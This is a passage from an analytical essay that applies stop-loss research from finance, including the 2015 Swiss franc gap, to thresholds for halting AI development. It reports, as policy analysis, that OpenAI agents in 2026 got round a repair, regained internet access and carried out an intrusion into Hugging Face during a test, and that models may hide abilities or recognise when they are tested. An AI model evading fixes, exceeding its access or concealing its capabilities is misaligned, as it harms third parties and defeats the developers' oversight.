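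All this suggests mean reversion, with repairs causing the recovery. But the hundredfold difference compares one model with and without safeguards, so it does not track OpenAI's models from month to month. A developer that has just built a test for its latest fault will also tend to improve on that fault in particular, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

Some improvement would probably appear even if nobody repaired anything. If the severity of each month's worst incident were random, a milder month would usually follow an exceptionally bad one. This effect, called regression to the mean, may alone explain why the two months after July were milder.

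A more basic difference from the stock market is that share prices can rebound whether or not a particular investor sells, while AI faults persist until someone fixes them. Fixing them may be easier, or only possible, while the work is halted. OpenAI's repair in early July took a few days, and agents had got round it by the day it was finished. Its much larger set of repairs came later, while it had some training on hold. If the halt helped to produce the improvement, that is a reason to halt. Applying the finance result would then lead to the wrong conclusion, because it treats the recovery as something an investor misses by selling.

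Expected harm also depends on how much damage each harmful act does. If a developer makes harmful acts ten times rarer, but its next model can do twenty times as much damage with each one, expected harm doubles. Amodei makes a version of this argument about more capable agents. A developer could therefore take reassurance from a falling incident count while expected harm is rising.

### A change of pace

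The leading candidate for a change of regime in AI is the point when AI systems start doing much of the work of building better ones. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of AI companies warned of a "real risk" that development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which the research organisation calls a rough note, proposes a way to spot such a change. It focuses on software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms and methods that let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power. The danger threshold is AI that could triple the pace of a developer's software progress from its 2020–23 level. At triple the pace, a developer that used to halve the computing power it needed every year would halve it three times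 a year, an eightfold reduction.

Forethought sets a warning sign below that level. It recommends that a developer pause if, plausibly because of AI, it makes as much software progress in 18 months as would have taken three years at the old pace, unless it already has strong protections. These include outside approval of high-stakes decisions and security that could stop a government from stealing the model.

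Measuring three years' worth of progress helps avoid reacting to a lucky few months, but it delays the warning. Suppose a developer's pace jumps overnight from normal to triple. Nine months later, the previous 18 months contain nine months at the normal pace, worth 0.75 years of progress, and nine months at triple pace, worth 2.25 years. The total reaches three years only at that point, so the warning comes nine months after the developer has passed the danger threshold. Forethought would accept a shorter measure, one year's worth of progress in six months, if AI were very likely the cause. That measure would take three months to trigger in the same example.

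Forethought recognises that a sudden jump would defeat this kind of warning, so it adds another, based on whether AI can carry out many research tasks on its own. This test has to be easy enough that a model which failed it could not plausibly triple the pace, but it does not have to measure the speed-up accurately.

By late 2026, there was some evidence that the pace had increased. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised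 if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 if models from all developers are included, as Bot Mutiny also reports. METR suggests that the gap may exist because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

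METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that figure is right, a pace that doubled with AI's help would have reached only about 1.2 times its old level without it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed from the published version, so outsiders cannot check how strongly it supports METR's conclusions.

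These figures are consistent with either a single switch to a new state or a gradual speed-up in AI development, because the averages for the months before and after October 2025 would differ in both cases. After a single switch, the pace might stay at about double. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, the process has momentum. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a naive extrapolation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

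It was also hard to tell when Anthropic reached double the old pace. In August, the company said in the public version of a report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. These measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Cotra reads the November evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

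Faster AI research brings forward the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, so it is not necessarily bad. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Faster research is risky because safeguards may not speed up with it. Suppose a developer is 18 months from a dangerous capability and needs 12 months to build the matching safeguard, which leaves six months to spare. If capability research doubles in speed and safeguard work doesn't speed up, the capability arrives in nine months and the safeguard is three months late.

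### Faster research and slower effects

Some researchers doubt that a faster pace inside AI companies will quickly change much outside them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless people found better ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor gave an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

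Kapoor and colleagues also question the usual measures of AI's ability to improve itself, most of which use tasks where success is easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the AI agents' papers. This gives some reason to treat METR's twofold estimate as a rough upper limit on how much faster research is going overall, although the measured speed-up on well-specified tasks would still be real.

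Their argument applies better to AI's benefits than to some of its harms. If hospitals and firms adopt AI slowly, most of its benefits will arrive slowly, and so will any harm that depends on wide use. The Hugging Face intrusion did not depend on adoption, because an unreleased model carried out most of it during an internal test. If many benefits are slow and some harms are fast, society might lose less from a halt of a few months than the speed of research suggests, because people would still be learning to use the models they already had.

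Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat slower progress as the main protection against AI. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. A developer that accepted their view might still want a halt threshold for dangers inside its own systems, where social and organisational bottlenecks offer little protection.

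### Too few observations

There is far too little evidence from AI development to estimate a serial correlation like the one measured in stock returns. The standard error of such an estimate is roughly 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of independent observations. Kaminski and Lo had about 4,700 trading days, which gives a standard error of about 0.015, so their estimate of −0.06 for the S&P futures was four standard errors from zero. Five monthly observations, from May to September 2026, would give a standard error of about 0.45. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with reasonable confidence would take about 100 independent months, or more than eight years, and the process would have to stay the same throughout.

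With so few observations, a pattern can easily appear by chance. If the severity of incidents in May, June and July had been random, there would still have been a one-in-six chance that they came in order from mildest to worst.

The observations are also not independent. OpenAI's timeline lists sixteen events, but they largely involve the same research programme and software, and in July the agents were copying one another's methods. If every pair of sixteen observations had a correlation of 0.5, together they would provide about as much information about the average as 1.9 independent observations (16 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.5)). The true correlation is unknown, but it seems fairer to treat the sequence as one or two episodes than as sixteen. The same problem affects evidence on the pace of research, because successive models from one company share staff, methods and often code.

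More disclosure can also make the record look worse. Suppose a developer has 20 minor incidents every month. It publishes one in twenty until a scandal, and one in four afterwards. The published number rises from one a month to five, although nothing about the models has changed.

When a developer searches its old records after an accident, it will tend to find a cluster of earlier incidents just before it. Something like this may have happened in 2026. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company before the July intrusion. OpenAI had no legal duty to report even the intrusion, because the disclosure laws in California and New York cover only incidents that could kill or badly injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Three days after disclosing its role,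 OpenAI promised to publish a full technical report (Fortune, 2026), and its later review brought many of the events of May and June to public attention.

Better monitoring has a similar effect. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the July intrusion, but it now requires them for such work with its more capable models, so it will catch misbehaviour it would previously have missed.

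The rise in misbehaviour during OpenAI's training run is stronger evidence of momentum. The company applied its monitors to the run afterwards, so disclosure cannot explain the trend. But OpenAI had adjusted the monitors using what it learned from the incident. They may have been better at detecting the mature forms of the behaviour than the early ones, which would exaggerate the increase. Regular tests on a fixed set of tasks, with the same safeguards and monitors, would give a more reliable record.

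Measures of the pace of research have their own weaknesses. Forethought suggests using staff surveys and randomised trials to judge whether AI is causing a speed-up. But METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the company framed its questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

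### Choosing a threshold for each pattern

Since nobody can yet establish a single pattern, it makes more sense to match each threshold to the danger it is meant to catch.

If problems have momentum, a low threshold and a quick halt are better, because waiting lets them grow. The evidence for momentum is strongest within a single training run, where rewards can strengthen bad behaviour, so the natural response is to stop that run. OpenAI has a similar policy for its most severe alerts about misbehaving models, and expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A problem in one run is a weaker reason to halt all of a company's work, unless other runs share the fault.

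If developers can usually repair a fault while work continues, a higher threshold is better, because halting at every fault would do more harm than good. A developer might halt only if the fault returned after a repair. This rule would have triggered at OpenAI on 8 July, when agents regained access to the internet, two days before they started on Hugging Face. If the developer has to stop work to make the repair, it should halt sooner and for as long as the repair takes.

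To guard against a change of regime, developers need thresholds based on capability or the pace of research, because the dangerous state could be well under way by the time incidents occur. Forethought's warning at double the old pace is an example. The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, and the developer should decide beforehand how to treat a result just under the threshold, such as 1.97 times the old pace.

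Some incidents may not predict later ones. If a fault in a test system is random, halting after it would give up the benefits of continuing without avoiding any harm. Running monitors and other safeguards all the time would protect against such faults better than halting after an incident.

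## False triggers and missed triggers

Even a threshold that suits the danger can produce errors, because it depends on measurements that vary by chance. A false trigger is a halt when the danger is absent, and a missed trigger is a failure to halt when the danger is present. Making a threshold more sensitive usually reduces missed triggers but increases false ones. Finance researchers have worked out how often chance alone sets off a stop-loss, and similar arithmetic applies to tests of AI models.

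### How often chance triggers a stop

Suppose a share follows a random walk and has no tendency to rise or fall. The chance that its price touches the stop at some point is:

Chance of touching the stop = 2Φ(−γ ÷ (σ√T))

γ (gamma) is the loss that triggers the sale, σ is the share's yearly volatility and T is the number of years the stop stays in place. σ√T is therefore the standard deviation of the return over the whole period. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given value. Φ(−1), for example, is about 16%, the chance of a result more than one standard deviation below average.

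If a share's volatility is 20% a year, a 10% stop is half a standard deviation away. Φ(−0.5) is about 31%, and the chance of hitting the stop during the year is double that, about 62%. A 20% stop is a full standard deviation away, and the share hits it in about 32% of years.

The formula includes a 2 because a share that has just touched the stop is as likely to end the year above that level as below it. For every path that ends below the stop, another touches it and recovers. An investor who sells at the stop will therefore see the share finish the year above the sale price about half the time, even though the rule and the broker both worked correctly.

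Most investments rise on average, which makes false triggers rarer, but volatility can easily outweigh this. In *Stop-loss and Investment Returns*, Acar and Toffel (2000) give the example of a 5% stop on an asset that returns 10% a year on average. The stop triggers in 1.68% of years if volatility is 5%, but in 69.29% if volatility is 20%.

Acar and Toffel also tested daily stops on futures prices from December 1984 to May 2000. Their hypothetical investor bought at the start of each day and sold at the close, or earlier if the price fell by one standard deviation of the daily move (1.10% for the S&P 500). The stop would have triggered on 31% of days if prices had followed a random walk with normally distributed returns, but it actually triggered on 18% of days for the S&P 500 and 24% for US Treasury bonds.

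A few extreme days probably explain part of the difference. Without two days in October 1987, the S&P's standard deviation would have been 0.96% instead of 1.10%, so the crash and rebound pushed the stop further from an ordinary day's prices. The formula is best treated as a rough guide, especially for anything that is usually calm but occasionally moves violently.

The stops reduced the average return on the S&P from 10.62% to 9.92% a year, but raised it from 5.16% to 7.07% on Treasury bonds and from 0.73% to 1.95% on yen futures. Acar and Toffel take these increases as a possible sign of momentum. However, they assumed every sale took place exactly at the stop price. The bond stop triggered about 60 times a year, so selling at prices roughly 0.03% worse than the stop would have eliminated its gain of 1.91 percentage points.

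### Trading costs and tight stops

Frequent triggers are expensive because the investor pays to sell and again to buy back. In another of Acar and Toffel's examples, an asset returns 20% a year on average with 10% volatility. Before costs, a yearly stop of 5% and a daily stop of 0.70% give the same expected return. But by their formula, the yearly stop triggers in about 13% of years and the daily one on about 23% of days, or 58 times a year. If selling and buying back together cost 0.1%, the daily stop costs almost 6 percentage points a year and the yearly one almost nothing.

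Lo and Remorov (2017), in *Stop-loss strategies with serial correlation, regime switching, and transaction costs*, added transaction costs to the kind of analysis Kaminski and Lo had done. In a large sample of US shares, tight stops tended to do worse than holding the shares, because they caused too much trading. Stops could do better on shares with enough momentum, but that condition may be hard to meet. Acar and Toffel calculate that, for an asset with a 10% return and 10% volatility, a daily rule of selling after a fall needs a serial correlation above 0.075 to beat holding, even before costs. They put most daily correlations in financial markets below 0.04.

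There is a stronger case for using stops to reduce risk. *The value of stop loss strategies* (Lei and Li, 2009) examined individual shares on two US exchanges from 1970 to 2005, using several thresholds and holding periods, and considered possible future price paths as well as past ones. Stops neither reduced nor increased investors' losses compared with holding, but one type did reduce risk. *Using Trailing Stop Losses to Reduce Risk* (LeCompte) identifies it as the trailing stop, which measures the fall from the highest price so far.

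*Essays on Stop-loss Rules* (Dai, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about trailing stops on US shares. The stops earned less on average than a benchmark portfolio chosen for its balance of risk and return, but they reduced overall risk and the risk of large losses, especially in falling markets. Wider stops still reduced risk after trading costs. *Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk*, a summary of the same research, reports that the stops also had lower Sharpe ratios than the benchmark, which means their lower risk did not fully make up for their lower return.

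Dai, however, found that stops raised average returns, even after costs, when used to decide how to divide money among national stock markets, though Lo and Remorov found that stops did little to reduce the risk of large losses. On balance, a wide stop looks like reasonable insurance for an investor willing to pay for it, while a tight stop is usually worth its cost only when momentum is strong.

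For AI developers, halts have costs roughly similar to trading costs. Each halt may leave expensive computers idle, delay products and force staff to repeat tests before work restarts. A threshold that triggers often would incur these costs repeatedly, but a developer cannot simply loosen it if the danger might arrive suddenly.

### Choosing the threshold from past data

An investor might try to avoid false triggers by studying how far successful trades usually fall before they recover. Zambelli (2016) tried this in *Determining Optimal Stop-Loss Thresholds via Bayesian Analysis of Drawdown Distributions*, on 114 shares and funds between October 2014 and July 2016. The basic strategy bought when the hourly price was above its 20-hour average and sold when it fell below. Zambelli recorded the largest fall during each past trade, noted whether the trade ended in a profit, and set the stop at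 the level that would have given the highest expected return.

Adding this stop improved the result for only 59 of the 114 assets. The average improvement was 7.16% and the average deterioration was 8.20%, so the stop lost money overall. It tended to do better on assets with more past trades to base it on. A second version used many more artificial trades and improved the result for 65 assets, with an average gain of 0.65% across all 114. But if each asset's result had been a coin toss, 65 or more would still have improved about 8% of the time.

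Zambelli had roughly 180 to 330 trades for most assets. An AI developer using the same method would need a record of models that approached a threshold, including some that turned out to be harmless and some that turned out to be dangerous. Few models have come close to the most serious thresholds, and no developer would knowingly release dangerous ones to complete the record.

### False alarms in AI tests

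Developers usually run many tests on a model, and one worrying result may be enough to trigger a response. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

In practice, the results are likely to be correlated, because the same team often runs the tests with similar prompts and tools. If the 20 tests fell into five groups of four, and the tests within each group always gave the same result, the chance of at least one false alarm would fall to 23%. If all 20 always gave the same result, it would be 5%. In both cases the average would still be one false alarm per model, but the false alarms would come in clusters.

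Correlation between tests also makes missed triggers more likely. If two tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time when their results are independent and 10% of the time when they always agree.

The developer could instead make every test less sensitive. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 20 independent tests would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% on each test. Suppose the scores of harmless and dangerous models are normally distributed with the same spread, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 90% of dangerous models. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.26% would reduce the share it catches to about 55%. If each test covers a different danger, the developer would miss almost half the dangerous models.

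The meaning of an alarm also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a set of tests raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dangerous models | 45 | 5 |
| 950 harmless models | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, or about 32%, even though the tests catch nine out of ten dangerous models. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are many more harmless models than dangerous ones. In Kaminski and Lo's stock market data, a stop needed to be right about 34% of the time, so 32% would have been slightly too low.

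### How accurate an alarm has to be

The required accuracy may be far lower for AI, because the possible losses are so much larger than the gains from continuing. As an illustration, suppose that continuing is worth +1 if a model is harmless and −99 if it is dangerous, and that halting is worth 0. By the formula used earlier for good and bad market states, the required accuracy is:

(1 − 0) ÷ (1 − (−99)) = 1%

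Halting breaks even when 1% of halts are correct, because in 100 halts the developer gives up a benefit of 1 unit 99 times and avoids a loss of 99 units once. In the table, 32% of the alarms are correct, so halting is worthwhile. Halting on the 95 false alarms gives up 95 units of benefit, and halting on the 45 correct ones prevents losses of 4,455 units.

But with these payoffs, almost any reason to halt would be good enough. A random halt would be right 5% of the time, because 5% of the models are dangerous. Continuing with all 1,000 models would be worth 950 − 4,950 = −4,000, so the developer would do better to halt them all.

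The tests are valuable here mainly because they identify models that the developer can keep working on. Of the 860 models that raise no alarm, 5 are dangerous, or about 0.6%. That is below the 1% break-even level, so the developer can continue with those models for a net gain of 360 units. A fairly small rise in missed triggers would change this. If the tests caught only 80% of dangerous models, 10 of the 865 without an alarm would be dangerous, or about 1.2%, and the developer should halt work on all 865 too.

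All this depends heavily on the assumed size of the catastrophe. The table below shows the effect of changing that size for the original tests, with the other two payoffs unchanged.

| Value of continuing with a dangerous model | Required accuracy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | Continue even after an alarm |
| −9 | 10% | Continue unless there is an alarm |
| −99 | 1% | Halt until the tests find no danger |
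| −999 | 0.1% | Halt even if the tests find no danger |

Two developers could therefore agree on every test result and still reach opposite decisions because they assume different losses, and there is no past catastrophe to settle the disagreement. People can also justify the decision they already want by assuming a loss large enough to support a halt or small enough to support continuing. It would help if developers published their assumed losses before seeing the test results.

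The value of 0 for a halt is also an assumption. If the developer lost 1 unit by halting, whether or not the model was dangerous, the required accuracy would double to 2%. That is still low, but a developer that halted often would take that loss many times.

### False alarms and credibility

These calculations treat every halt as a separate decision, but people remember earlier alarms. If alarms are right 32% of the time, there is a 31% chance that the first three are all false. Repeated false alarms might lead staff, investors or governments to ignore a correct one.

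Suppose a government official thinks the tests are equally likely to be useless or as good as in the example. Alarms from useless tests would be right only 5% of the time. Before any alarms, the official expects the first alarm to have about a 19% chance of being right. After three false alarms, the official should lower the chance that the tests are good from 50% to 27% and expect the next alarm to have about a 12% chance of being right.

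A 12% chance is still ample reason to halt if the potential loss is 99. If the potential loss is only 6, the required accuracy rises to 14%, so the official would have supported the first halt but not the fourth. Credibility therefore matters most when people disagree about how bad the danger is, because those who expect smaller losses will stop heeding the alarms first.

A correct alarm can also hurt credibility, because outsiders may not be able to tell that the halt prevented a disaster. An official who counts every uneventful halt as a false alarm will gradually lose confidence even in very accurate tests.

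Developers can reduce the harm from false and missed triggers by responding to an uncertain alarm with something less disruptive than a halt, such as extra safeguards. Two leading developers did this in 2025.

### Precautionary triggers in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. These were protections against model theft and against misuse, mainly for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but it could no longer confidently rule this out.

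OpenAI did something similar in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as having reached the High level in biology and chemistry, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, and described the decision as a precaution.

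Neither company had to stop work, because each had safeguards ready. Anthropic's included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. In a February 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic described the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards to the company as reasonable. If the model was in fact below the threshold, the main downsides of the false trigger were probably the cost of the safeguards and some inconvenience to legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the classifiers blocked.

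Both companies acted because they could not rule out the danger. This resembles the policy for a loss of 99 in the table above, under which a developer needs a clean result before it goes ahead. The policy makes sense when safeguards are easy to adopt and a missed trigger could be disastrous. It would be much harder to follow if every doubtful result meant halting for months.

These cases are limited evidence of whether the thresholds were accurate. The absence of a biological attack after the safeguards were in place could mean that the safeguards worked, that the models were never capable enough to help, or that nobody seriously tried. The companies avoided deciding whether the models had crossed the threshold, but they also got no clear answer to guide the next decision.

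Anthropic acknowledged in the February 2026 review that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

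When nearly every model passes a test, another pass is weak evidence of danger. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and 99% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones pass. A pass would raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to only about 5.5%. In the earlier example, where 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones set off the alarm, an alarm raised that chance from 5% to 32%.

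Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but the ambiguity made this harder. It could adopt its own safeguards while in doubt, but found that it had a weak case for asking others to do the same. This hurt its credibility even if none of the alarms was false.

### Acceleration without an alarm

The clearest candidate for a missed trigger comes from August 2026, when Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version of the report was a speedup of just below 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x.

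METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's own figure of 1.97, calculated from one indicator, is almost no evidence that the true speed-up was below 2. With a hypothetical margin of error of 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 42%, and METR's actual uncertainty was wider. Reporting only that the estimate fell below the threshold hid the nearly even chance that the true speed-up was above it.

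In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a document for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the document to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the declaration came almost four months late. At double the old pace, nearly eight months' worth of progress would happen in that time.

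The delay probably did little direct harm, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. An earlier declaration would not necessarily have led to a halt, because Anthropic's promises to delay work now depend on its competitors. But declaring earlier would have told outsiders sooner about a change that Anthropic had identified as important.

Anthropic also treated uncertainty differently in the two cases. In 2025, it could not tell whether a model had crossed the biology threshold, and it acted as if the model had. In August 2026, it reported that the pace of research was below the threshold, although it could not be sure of this. Such inconsistency would be easier to avoid if the policy specified in advance how to handle uncertain results.

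Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements between models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This weakness can cause both false triggers and missed triggers. Nearly every new model will cross a threshold that requires only a high score, while no model will cross one set beyond what the test can measure, however capable it becomes.

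The choice of measurement also matters. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while its models were improving only about twice as fast. Cotra explains how both could be roughly true. Part of AI progress comes from using more computing power, so doubling the overall pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding those improvements takes both experiments and researchers' time. If both matter equally, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast, and even faster as easy ideas run out.

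A threshold of 2 based on employees' own estimates would therefore have triggered much earlier than one based on the overall pace. It might be a useful early warning but would be a poor basis for a halt, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even the better evidence was hard to interpret. Much of the material that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

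Sometimes the threshold itself is poorly defined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February risk report, criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A threshold that required full automation would miss that danger even if every test were accurate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed weaknesses in the tests themselves, including the possibility that models have hidden abilities or recognise when they are being tested.

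Developers can also move a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking to cause harm. The Next Web reports that the company changed this in 2026 to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic then concluded that its models might significantly help people seeking to cause harm but did not meet the new threshold.

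Anthropic made a similar change for research automation. Until February 2026, it had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. GovAI notes that reaching this threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced it with the threshold for doubling the pace of progress.

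Rewording a threshold may be a sensible way to prevent false triggers, but it may also turn a correct trigger into a missed one. Outsiders can't easily tell which has happened. They could judge better if the developer reported, for at least one round of tests, whether its models would have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

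## Jumping past the threshold

Even an accurate test of a well-chosen threshold can come too late. A halt prevents harm only if the developer has time to act after the model crosses the threshold and before it reaches the level the halt is meant to prevent. In markets, prices sometimes jump from one side of a stop to the other, with no chance to sell in between. Traders call this a gap, and AI capabilities can similarly jump past a halt threshold.

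### Why a stop at 90 can sell at 70

Suppose the share bought at 100 closes at 92. Overnight the company reports terrible results, and the next morning the most any buyer will pay is 70. The price is now below 90, so the broker sells at 70, and the investor loses 30 instead of the planned 10.

The broker has done nothing wrong. The SEC, the US markets regulator, warns in its *Investor Bulletin* that the sale price can be very different from the stop price when the market is moving fast. The investor could instead use a stop-limit order, which also sets a lowest acceptable price, but then a sale is not guaranteed if the price gaps below that limit. With a limit of 85, the broker would not sell at 70, so the investor would still own the share and would lose more money if it fell to 40.

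FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, says in its guide *Stop Orders* that these risks led the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and BATS to stop accepting stop orders, although brokers may still offer them. FINRA also says that stops can add to the selling during a steep fall, which makes a sale well below the stop more likely.

A gap does not necessarily make a stop worse than no stop. An investor without one would also have lost 30 a share by the morning, so by Kaminski and Lo's accounting, the stop's value depends on what the share does after reaching 70. The danger is relying on the stop. Someone who would normally buy 100 shares might buy 300 because the stop seems to cap the loss at 3,000, and then lose 9,000 in the gap.

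### The Swiss franc in January 2015

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, largely by buying euros. Many traders bet that the euro would rise, because the bank seemed to have ruled out a serious fall. Finance Magnates' *EUR/CHF Nosedives as SNB Abandons Floor, Freezing Trading Platforms* describes speculators who had made such bets with tight stops since 2011 and treated the trades as almost risk-free.

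At 9.30 a.m. UK time on 15 January 2015, the bank announced without warning that it would no longer defend the floor. Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data*, used the Bank of England's access to trading records to reconstruct what followed. The euro first traded below 1.20 francs after 47 seconds. The franc had risen 11% after two minutes, 19% after seven and 41% by 9.49, when the euro had fallen 29% to 0.85 francs. By about 10.10 the euro had recovered to 1.05 francs, where it stayed for most of the day.

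Traders also struggled to find anyone to trade with. In the first five minutes, they made 268 forward trades between the two currencies (agreements to exchange them at a later date). That was nearly 60 times the usual number, but the trades were small. The large banks that normally take the other side of their clients' trades held back for about 20 minutes. Trading in franc options practically stopped.

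Tregear (2020), in *Pushing at a closed door*, describes how a currency-trading company owned by two Taiwanese investors lost money through the broker FXCM. The company had bet about $3.6 million on the euro, with stops at 1.17911 francs. The euro fell past that level within 43 seconds and was worth one franc within 90. (The Bank of England's data show a slower fall, to about 1.08 after two minutes, perhaps because the prices came from different trading platforms.) FXCM's systems suspended trading when they detected abnormal prices. By the company's own account, it had lost $600,000 by the time FXCM closed the positions. A sale at 1.17911 would have cost it about $63,000, if the position was worth $3.6 million when the euro stood at 1.20.

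The client sued and lost. Under its contract, a stop order became binding only once FXCM accepted and executed it, because the trigger price might not be available in a fast market.

Such losses spread to the brokers because their clients traded with borrowed money. Suppose a client deposits $1,000 and buys $20,000 worth of euros. A stop 2% below the current price should limit the loss to $400. If the euro falls 15% before the sale, the client loses $3,000, and the broker has to pay the $2,000 that the deposit doesn't cover if the client cannot.

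FXCM said that clients owed it $225 million, Gandel (2015) reported the next day in *Individual investors lose more than $400 million on bad Swiss currency bets*. Interactive Brokers was exposed to $120 million of client losses, and IG Group lost nearly $50 million. Alpari's UK business became insolvent, and FXCM needed $300 million in emergency financing. A month earlier, FXCM's chief executive had said that borrowing appealed to currency traders because "currencies don't move that much".

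Saxo Bank, a Danish broker, retroactively changed the prices on its clients' trades and told them 12 hours later. It still risked losing up to $107 million, according to Swissinfo's *Saxo Ordered to Hand Franc-Trade Details to FSA Amid Complaints*. *Saxo Bank Wins Swiss Franc Case* (Kimberley, 2019) reports that Denmark's Supreme Court found no fault with the bank for executing trades at prices below clients' stops. So courts in both England and Denmark left clients to bear the cost of the gap.

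The franc's rise over the whole day was 23 times the standard deviation of its daily changes in the previous eight years. But Cielinska and colleagues note that the floor had made that standard deviation artificially low. Traders who judged the risk from recent prices were relying on a period when the central bank was preventing the kind of rise they needed to worry about.

### Overnight gaps in ordinary shares

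The franc was an extreme case. *On the efficacy of stop-loss rules in the presence of overnight gaps* (Arratia and Dorador, 2019) examines how much gaps matter in more normal conditions, using 204,120 overnight price changes from 30 heavily traded US shares over 27 years. A share opened at least 0.1% away from its previous close on about 78% of days. The average overnight change was a rise of 0.05%.

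Arratia and Dorador then simulated hourly share prices with and without gaps, and compared four stop rules with simply holding the share. The most successful rule sold the share once it had fallen a fixed percentage from its highest price so far. In one set of simulations with gaps, this rule reduced the average return from 5.01% to 4.04% a year but raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.29 to 0.81. Without gaps, the Sharpe ratio improved by about as much, but the average return fell further, by 2.5 percentage points. Arratia and Dorador conclude that gaps harm stops less than people assume, because large overnight falls attract attention but are rare.

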